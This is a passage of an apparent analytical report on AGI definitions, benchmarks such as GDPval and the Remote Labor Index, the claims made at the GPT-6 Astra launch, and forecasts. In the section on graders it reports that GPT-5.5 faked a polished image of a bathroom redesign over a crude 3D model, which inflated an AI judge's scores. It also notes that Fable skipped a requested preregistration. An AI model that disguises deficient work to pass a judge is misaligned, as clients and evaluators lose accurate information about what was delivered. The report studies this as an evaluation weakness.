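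|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with the Cowork harness | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | 38 |

With 240 projects, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5's score runs from about 11% to 20%. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and later models, which may do better.

Part of the increase comes from a better harness. According to Brand and Burnham, the first systems had one hour for each project and lacked much of the software they needed. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the three newest models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. The harness probably doesn't explain most of the gain, though, because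 Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after an earlier round of improvements that included more time and software.

The share of projects an AI system passes can also overstate its share of the work by value. Manus passed 2.5% of the projects at launch, but Mazeika and colleagues calculated that these were worth $1,720 of the total $143,991, or 1.2%.

Failures at launch were often basic. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One system delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. The newer models' failures are less obvious. Fable 5's engagement ring design looked much better than earlier attempts, but on close inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude, and the Center for AI Safety judged that a client would not accept it.

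### Why the results are so different

The top scores on the two tests come from different models and dates, but OpenAI's GPT-5 was tested on both in 2025. It had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | written by professionals | mostly past freelance jobs |
| Average human time | about 7 hours | about 29 hours |
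| Typical output | reports, spreadsheets, slides | video, 3D models, designs, audio |
| Standard | graders prefer it or call it a tie | at least as good, and a client would accept it |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 1.7% |

Missing information probably explains little of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. It has been proposed as an explanation because GDPval gives detailed instructions, which Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* contrasts with the "underspecified" briefs that freelancers receive. But Mazeika and colleagues say that the Remote Labor Index's briefs and files contain enough information to complete each project, and Brand and Burnham also found that both tests supply everything the worker needs. Detail does help, since GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut its GDPval prompts to 42% of their length by leaving out things like where to find the data. Missing information matters more for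 the gap between either test and ordinary office work, which is rarely so well defined.

Project length does not seem to explain the gap between the two benchmarks, because models succeed about as often on long Remote Labor Index projects as on short ones. The Center for AI Safety concluded that time horizons do not fit these data. Models still fail at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Length does appear to matter within GDPval, where win rates fall as tasks get longer, and Remote Labor Index projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks on average.

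APEX-Agents, a test that Brand and Burnham compared with the other two, gives another reason to doubt that task length matters most. Its tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law take experts only about two hours, but the top score in February 2026 was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval. The comparison is imperfect because the designers deliberately made the tasks hard for AI and filled the test computer with irrelevant files.

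The kind of output is a better explanation. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, and the worker delivers text or office documents. Brand and Burnham attribute the Remote Labor Index's emphasis on multimedia to a practical rule that evaluators must be able to judge the output by looking at it or listening to it. AI models are generally weaker with images, sound and video than with text. Checking a 3D model also means opening it in the right program and inspecting it from several sides, which AI agents do badly. The successes only partly fit this explanation. They include reports and code for interactive charts, but also logos and sound effects, so AI models can do some multimedia work well enough for a client.

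A stricter standard of acceptance in the Remote Labor Index does not clearly explain the gap. GDPval is harsher in one respect, because usable work loses if the grader prefers the professional's version. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often called the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated only about 29% of the losses as bad or catastrophic, and at that rate at most about 18% of all GPT-5's GDPval work was unfit for use. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators also spent less time looking for faults than GDPval's graders did, about 11 minutes per project on average.

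Neither test supports a claim about most economically valuable work. GDPval leaves out occupations that are mainly physical, and both tests leave out work that depends on talking to other people. The Remote Labor Index also excludes teamwork and projects whose effects take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Brand and Burnham expect AI systems that score highly to change how people do these jobs, with more delegating and checking, but not to replace the people who do them.

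### How far graders agree

GDPval's graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. The evaluators of the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, which sounds much better but may not be. When nearly every project fails, two evaluators can agree on nearly every project without agreeing about which ones deserve to pass. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

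If GDPval's graders picked each side about half the time, they would agree on 50% of comparisons by chance, and κ, which measures agreement corrected for chance, would be (0.71 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 0.42. If each evaluator of the Remote Labor Index passed 5% of projects, chance agreement would be 90.5% and κ would be about 0.41. If each passed only 2.5%, chance agreement would be about 95%, slightly more than the evaluators achieved. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave no measure of agreement corrected for chance.

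Human graders are expensive, so both groups tried automating the work. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five points less than the experts agreed with one another. The Center for AI Safety had a worse experience with its AI judge, which it had adjusted to match human evaluators' results on earlier models:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
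| Earlier models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models almost correctly but made the newest ones look two to three times as capable as they were. In a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the finished room. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice this, and AI judges are poor at operating the software. Newer models can therefore produce work that looks finished to an AI judge well before they can produce work a client would accept. An AI-graded leaderboard such as GDPval-AA may still be a good guide to which model is better.

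### From finished tasks to more output

A model that produces good work still may not save much time, because somebody has to check it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time needed when a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

- M is the time the model takes.
- R is the time a professional needs to review the result, 109 minutes on average.
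- w is the model's win rate.
- H is the time the professional would need to do the task alone, 404 minutes on average.

GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as a person, so it needed about 4.5 minutes. With a win rate of 39%, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which is only about 11% less than the professional would need alone. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the professional would need about 464 minutes and would do better to work alone.

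If a newer model won 60% of the time and the other numbers stayed the same, the expected time would fall to about 275 minutes, a saving of roughly a third. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that reviews may become quicker with practice, which would increase the saving. But the formula doesn't account for the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

Similar bottlenecks can limit what a whole organisation produces. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%. A simple model gives a similar figure. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent writing code, and AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast. The release then takes about 74 hours, which allows about 35% more releases. Even if writing code took no time, the remaining 60 hours would limit the increase to 67%. A score for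 coding tasks does not measure the work done in those 60 hours, which might include choosing features, testing or getting approval.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, from the same month, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic put the share at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Work that a company uses is more relevant to the paid-work definition than an invented test task, but Anthropic's own models make the ratings. If those models tend to overrate newer systems, as the Center for AI Safety's judge did, part of the increase could be rating error. The index also covers only one kind of work at one company.

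The work that people pay for is changing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this finding, but the finding illustrates a problem with measuring progress against any fixed set of jobs. If machines take over the old projects and clients start paying for new ones, a system could reach 100% on the Remote Labor Index and still be unable to do most of the work available by then.

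Mazeika and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general AI could also move on to the new work. Electronic calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, but when those people trained for other jobs, the calculators couldn't do those jobs. An AI that could do all current remote work without having trained narrowly for it would probably have many of the general skills people have, and could learn new jobs too. This is close to the kind of system Nilsson wanted. To check for this ability, a tester would need to give the system jobs that didn't exist when its developers trained it.

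### When the definition is part of a contract

The definition of AGI has also had legal consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its main investors. Their original agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology but excluded AGI, so the companies needed a way to decide when OpenAI had reached it. In December 2024, The Information reported that they had agreed to consider AGI achieved when OpenAI had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits.

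A profit threshold is more definite than "most economically valuable work", but profit is a poor measure of general ability. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product with hundreds of millions of users. It could also build a system that does nearly every job and earn much less, if competitors with equally good systems drove prices down to the cost of running them. The words "capable of generating" also leave room for argument, because someone has to forecast the profits before the company earns them.

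In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The new terms also made such a declaration less important. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products, including any developed after AGI, until 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until 2030 or until the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. Verification would also end the companies' revenue-sharing arrangement.

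The panel prevents OpenAI from deciding alone whether it has reached AGI. This is useful because OpenAI would gain from an early finding, which would end its obligation to share revenue with Microsoft, while Microsoft would gain from a late one. But the independent experts still need a standard, and the results available in early 2026 differed sharply by measure. On GDPval, a model had beaten experienced professionals more often than it lost to them, while on the Remote Labor Index, systems had failed about 96% of freelance projects.

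## The claim of September 2026 that AGI had arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day look back on the model as the first AGI. No panel of experts had to rule on this. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect, referring to the earlier agreement with Microsoft. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack that Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

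### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman hedged on whether AGI had arrived. He told reporters "I think it might be about this model" before closing the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he said "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said it might be the previous model, Astra or the next one, but that somewhere among them OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold".

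Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." Nvidia made the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang's financial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make his claim false. In an essay published the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and predicted that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

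Both men had been more specific earlier in the year. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, by which he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. If he was still using that definition in September, AGI as he defined it existed before Astra. Brockman said at about the same time that OpenAI was "70 to 80% there", and that AGI would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

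Neither man repeated these standards in September. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) finds no definition, test or threshold in either statement. The Next Web reports that Brockman was using OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", which is a loose definition with no threshold. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans the phrase refers to, what the system must be smarter at, and with what tools. OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently, in terms of paid work, so even a reader who accepts the company's own standard would have to choose between two definitions.

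### Which tests Astra had taken

The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It found direct evidence of how Astra performed on only some of them. ARC Prize had independently run ARC-AGI-3, which produced the two very different scores described earlier. OpenAI had reported its own results on mathematics, programming, computer use and professional work.

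Some of OpenAI's results bear on the standard Brockman had set earlier in the year. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a system operates a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multistep business tasks across several applications. People would fail some of these tasks too, but it is hard to describe a system that fails more than half of AutomationBench's tasks as able to do almost anything people do on a computer.

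The society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for two of the oldest proposals, Alan Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test. In the imitation game, a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from the machine's design. Newer models usually, but not always, keep the abilities of older ones. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the company Artificial Analysis found Astra worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at customer support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents.

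Other proposed tests need a robot. In the Wozniak Coffee Test, a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. Astra's results in software give no evidence of whether it could do this, though a definition of AGI limited to computer work wouldn't require it.

That week, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. An unreleased model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra had then helped to formalize and verify it. The AGI Society noted that the proof still needed independent scrutiny and that one system's abilities are not evidence of another's. The second point matters more for Huang's claim, which was about Astra, than for Brockman's "AGI era", which could include OpenAI's other systems.

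### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus responded to the launch with a test that he had agreed on long before Astra existed. In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet that it would. They sorted the tasks by the people who could be expected to do them:

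| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient humans | write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

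A panel of judges will decide the bet. Developers may adapt a system to a task using modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the result wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

If Brundage loses, he donates $20,000 to charity, and if Marcus loses, he donates $2,000. In purely financial terms, Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning for the bet to be worth taking. In an early count, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning.

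Public evidence bears on only some of the tasks:

- Video games. ARC-AGI-3 shows that Astra can learn unfamiliar games quickly, but they are small grid games, and the bet requires almost any new video game.
- Converting proofs. After a mathematician objected to the original wording, Marcus and Brundage suggested a test of 20 papers from different fields, with 20 successes required. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof suggests that it may be close, but it is one case, reported by the company that built the model.
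- Legal briefs. OpenAI reports that Astra's hallucination rate, the rate at which it makes things up, was 4.2% on internal tests. If Astra invented 4.2% of the cases it cited, and the errors were independent, only about 42% of briefs with 20 citations would be free of invented cases. OpenAI didn't measure the rate on legal briefs, so this is only an illustration of how strict "no invented cases" is.
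- Discoveries. The bounds on gaps between primes are new mathematics, but people worked on them with Astra, and the bet requires little or no human involvement.

Anyone could test the film and novel tasks with works released after a model's training ended, and ordinary viewers and readers could mark the answers. But judges would have to rely on taste to decide whether a screenplay is of Oscar calibre. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but wrote that success on ARC-AGI did not prove that AGI had arrived. A forum thread, *On Progress Toward AGI*, quotes him as saying that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks.

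Only six of the ten tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so to reach the threshold of eight a system must also do at least two of the other four. Even if one of those two is converting proofs, the other has to be producing a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery, so hardly any humans could pass. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects for this reason that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence than AGI.

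The complaint doesn't apply to what Marcus and Brundage agreed, which was that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, without saying that fewer would be strong evidence against it. Brundage would lose the bet if a model did only the six easier tasks, yet many people would call that model AGI.

### The exchange in Nature

In February 2026, seven months before Astra, Chen and colleagues had gone further than Brockman, arguing in Nature that a broad body of evidence already showed human-level intelligence in AI systems. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in the same journal. In a longer version of their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they say that this evidence rests largely on benchmarks and on success in the Turing test.

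Others had reached a similar conclusion much earlier. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes a 2023 essay in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced that AGI was already here. Agüera y Arcas separates generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general, though barely articulate. He argues that predicting text well requires a good deal of knowledge about the world, so a model that learns to do it can also do things nobody trained it for.

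Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that claims like Chen's depend on a weakened definition. In their account, AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and later writers replaced this with benchmark scores or economically useful work. But Gubrud's 1997 use of the term, which predates every definition they cite, was already about work.

Their objection to benchmarks is stronger. Besides contamination, they cite medical studies in which models still answered correctly after researchers removed key information, which suggests that the models had not been using it. The Turing test has a similar weakness, since the chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed it by exploiting gullible judges.

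They also argue that similar behaviour can come from different processes. In the 1960s, researchers trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the birds could then sort pictures they had never seen. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason abstractly. In a more recent comparison, language models and people often gave news sources the same reliability ratings, but people became less confident when the evidence was thin and the models often didn't.

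This argument fits poorly with the definition by Legg and Hutter that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite in support, because that definition does not depend on how an agent works inside. The news study also found a difference in confidence, which is behaviour that a better test could score. The argument is therefore a better case for harder behavioural tests than for the view that no behavioural test could be enough.

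The economic part of the reply is now the most outdated. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and evidence that only a minority of firms had seen meaningful returns. They find this hard to reconcile with general intelligence. Most of the studies they cite here date from 2023 to 2025 and concern much weaker models. Returns could also be small because AI doesn't speed up some parts of a job, as when the number of software releases rose far less than the amount of code.

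### Facts, definitions and the burden of proof

Some of the disagreement about Astra is factual, and more testing would reduce it. Marcus wrote that the key question was how robust Astra's ability to model new environments is. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would eat his hat if people didn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Anyone with access to the model can check this prediction.

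Even the published figures don't settle how often Astra makes things up. Live Science reports that OpenAI changed Astra's hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2.0% after the launch and then changed it back. Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 51% for Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two organizations' rates are too far apart to be measures of the same thing. Both fell sharply from one model to the next, which is good evidence of improvement, but readers can't interpret either rate without knowing what the test counts.

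If Walsh's prediction comes true, it would show that Astra is not AGI by his definition, which requires matching all human cognitive abilities. It would not show this by Brockman's, since he had said earlier in the year that the first AGI would still be "jagged". Agüera y Arcas considered the question settled by 2023. The three could agree on every test result and still disagree about AGI because they define it differently, so no further experiment would resolve their disagreement.

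Marcus and Forrester disagree about who bears the burden of proof. According to Forrester, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester answers that critics keep changing the criteria. Marcus had helped develop the definition published by Hendrycks and colleagues, which includes a score and a threshold for AGI, but he then pointed to ten tasks that are harder in several respects.

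Marcus is right that anyone who announces that AGI has arrived should say what has arrived. Brockman left readers to decide, though he was better placed to do so. But people who deny that AGI has arrived also need a standard, and they should keep to it when a new model comes out. Johnson says she doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI because there is no stable definition to judge it by. That is a reason to reject Brockman's claim as unsupported, but not to think it false.

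### Mollick's "jagged AGI"

In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, defined AGI in his newsletter One Useful Thing as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He admitted that this leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. He then tried Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 on a range of projects and concluded that it was "almost" AGI, or what he calls "Jagged AGI".

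Fable turned a tiny USB keyboard into a game console with six games, although Mollick knew of no public instructions for doing so. Asked to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year, it considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It then read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. The plan would have impressed Mollick if a team of his MBA students had written it. He stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

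Fable's failures were mostly errors of judgement. Mollick asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It first made an accurate but joyless website with tests, and then a childish game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but hadn't found any of them itself.

Fable also wrote an economics paper on how fees affect the number of new companies. Mollick thought the research design was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because Fable answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked Fable to preregister its plans, meaning to fix them publicly before seeing the results, but it didn't.

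In these cases, Mollick found strengths and weaknesses within a single task, which the profiles by Hendrycks and colleagues would miss. One paper had an expert's research design but a beginner's judgment of how long it should be. A benchmark that records the paper only as a pass or a fail loses this information.

His evidence is informal. He alone chose the projects, judged the results and compared them with students he remembered, and no human experts did the same work alongside the model. He also says that no human has fully checked the economics paper. But unlike Brockman and Huang, he lets readers look at much of the work and decide whether they agree with "almost".

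### Whether AGI is worth measuring at all

Some critics would drop the question altogether. The position paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, whose table of competing definitions came up earlier, states its recommendation in its title. Johnson's objections to the paid-work definition also support this view. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward, so a measure based on it favours productivity over things like care and ethical judgement. A score that looks technical would then depend on what the definition's writer decided was important.

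Siegler doubts that there will be a single moment when everything changes, which is what a declaration of arrival implies. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, describes AGI as a term that companies took up in the 2010s and later made central to their marketing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

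OpenAI's and governments' decisions about Astra support these critics. OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities because the model had crossed the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity, a much narrower standard than AGI. The US government's voluntary review covers models that officials select through a classified benchmarking process. In the EU, missing documentation or a warning from a scientific panel can trigger an evaluation. None of these procedures requires anyone to decide whether a model is AGI.

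The term AGI affects what people do, even if it is not a good one. Musser writes that it has steered trillions of dollars in investment. Marcus has described the bet that AGI is close as "literally a trillion dollar bet", though he thinks its premise is wrong. OpenAI and Microsoft once made rights to technology depend on AGI. If people commit money on this scale because they expect AGI, someone should check whether it is getting closer, and that requires asking what they expect the system to be able to do.

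It is less clear how much the term "AGI" moves investors. Three days after Huang's post, Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that investors didn't care. They may have expected the announcement, or they may follow revenue whatever anyone calls the model. The post also gave them little to act on, because Huang didn't name anything Astra could do that earlier models couldn't.

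## Forecasts: how the chosen measure moves the date

Among forecasters who think AGI has not yet arrived, median dates for AGI or something close to it range from 2028 to 2098. Much of that range comes from the wording of their questions. Metaculus (2023), a site where anyone can submit predictions, uses lists of tests. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when AI companies could manage without human programmers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a standard based on professional work. The research group AI Impacts asks published AI researchers about machines that outperform people, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the group's latest survey results.

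| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo (April 2026) | AI replaces programmers at an AI company | mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" (July 2026) | one system passes four tests | August 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland (April 2026) | AI replaces programmers at an AI company | mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" (July 2026) | one system passes four harder tests, including a robot task | October 2032 |
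| AI Impacts, tasks (December 2024) | machines beat people at every task | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts (spring 2026) | AI beats top professionals in every desk job | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, occupations (December 2024) | machines beat people at every occupation | 2098 |

### Metaculus's lists of tests

A forecasting question needs resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide when it counts as answered. Metaculus opened its question on "weakly general AI" in January 2020. A single system must meet four conditions:

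| Condition | Current evidence |
|---|---|
| Pass a text-only Turing test hard enough to win the silver Loebner Prize | Programs have passed other Turing tests, but nobody has held the Loebner contest for years |
| Score 90% on WinoGrande or a similar common-sense test | Probably met. The formula by Ho and colleagues predicts 93% for GPT-5 |
| Reach the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | The score should be easy for models that solve FrontierMath problems. The training limit is a problem |
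| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Only indirect. Astra learns the ARC-AGI-3 games quickly, but nothing in them moves until the player acts |

The system also has to be unified enough to explain its own SAT answers, for example, so four separate programs would not count.

The training limit could exclude every leading model, however good it is at mathematics, because companies train their models on vast amounts of public text that almost certainly includes more than ten SAT exams. The limit made sense in 2020 as a guard against contamination, but if applied strictly today, it measures how companies collect data more than what their models can do.

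An early version of Metaculus' question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, could be settled by a public demonstration or by a credible statement from the developers that their system was able to meet the criteria. The question's author and two AI experts would rule on disputes. The date may therefore depend on whether a company tests its model on the 1984 video game included in the criteria.

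The "first general AI system" question is much harder, mainly because of one condition:

| Condition | Current evidence |
|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine | Doubtful. Even GDPval's graders, who weren't trying to, sometimes recognised a model by its em dashes |
| Control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions | Furthest from being met. METR put one 2025 model's time horizon for making coffee at about two minutes |
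| Average 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in each subject | Models reached the average in 2024. A subject with many faulty questions could still block the second part |
| Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tests, on the first try | Probably within reach, given results on harder programming tests |

A system that could do every desk job but couldn't handle small plastic parts would not meet this question's criteria, though it would count as AGI under most of the definitions used since robotics fell behind.

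The two Metaculus dates have recently moved in opposite directions. On 31 August 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027. By the end of October it was 17 October 2027, and on 26 July 2026 Metaculus' list of questions showed 23 August 2028, 16 months later than the forecast from less than 11 months before. Over the same period, the date for the harder question moved slightly earlier, from June 2033 in October 2025 to September 2032 in March 2026, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, and then to October 2032.

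The first date probably moved back because forecasters increasingly doubt that anyone will run the old tests or waive the limit on SAT exams. If they had become more pessimistic about AI, both dates should have moved back. A news story that cites the first date as a forecast of AGI would be partly reporting whether forecasters expect the tests to be run or the limit waived.

Forecasts with the same criteria can also give different dates. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a small prediction market that copies the harder Metaculus question, had an expected date of 2036. Part of the difference arises because Manifold shows an average, which a few very late guesses can push later, while Metaculus shows a median.

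### Replacing programmers and outperforming professionals

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that it published in April 2025. The project's main milestone is the "Automated Coder". An AI system qualifies when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

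The Automated Coder milestone tests one occupation at a few companies. A system that meets it might still be unable to run an experiment or negotiate a contract. The project considers it important because automated coding could speed up AI research, which could then bring the other abilities sooner. The project uses the term AGI for a separate milestone, a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

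The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers far more work. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes this another measure that depends on a system's weakest result. A system that met the standard in law, medicine, accounting and programming but not in film editing would not count as AGI. A footnote to the institute's article describes the standard differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is harder because the best person in a field is well above the 90th percentile, but easier because a system could fail at a whole occupation and still succeed at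 "the vast majority" of tasks.

The institute's 2050 date is also easy to misread, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute asked its panel of experts how likely it is that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this will happen if it does. The median answers were 80% and 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40% (80% of 50%). The experts' 75% date, on the same assumption, was 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057. These figures are rough, because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly.

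Forecasters on this panel are also predicting a vote, so they have to guess how their colleagues will read the definition. Researchers already disagree under a looser definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. About 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% within three to five. In this small sample, about two thirds thought AGI was already here or expected it by 2031.

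### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts provides the clearest evidence that a question's wording changes the forecast date, because it asks the same population two versions of the question. It defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when AI can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines full automation of labour as the point when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

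In the 2023 survey, the median dates were 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. In the latest survey, they were 2042 and 2098, so the gap shrank from 69 years to 56. That is still about three times the change over eight years of AI progress, during which the median for every task moved by 19 years, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 survey.

The gap is also in the wrong direction. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. Full automation of labour ought to come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, in their paper with colleagues on the 2023 survey, say they don't know what causes the gap, but they describe some differences between the questions:

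- Researchers who got the occupation question first estimated dates for several particular jobs. Thinking about a stubborn case may have made them more cautious about all jobs.
- Only the task question told researchers to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- People may not see an occupation as just a set of tasks, as with the accountant who is responsible for mistakes.

Different researchers answered the two questions, so nobody had to notice or explain an inconsistency in their own answers.

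*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for decision-makers, offers another explanation, which is that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. AI Impacts' definition refers to machines that people *could* build, whether or not employers have installed them. But some researchers may have had deployment in mind anyway, which would help to explain the later date.

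AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to the two questions and showing how widely they vary. This is better than quoting only the earlier date, as most news coverage does, but a combined median would fall in the decades between the two separate medians and might be a date that few of the researchers would defend.

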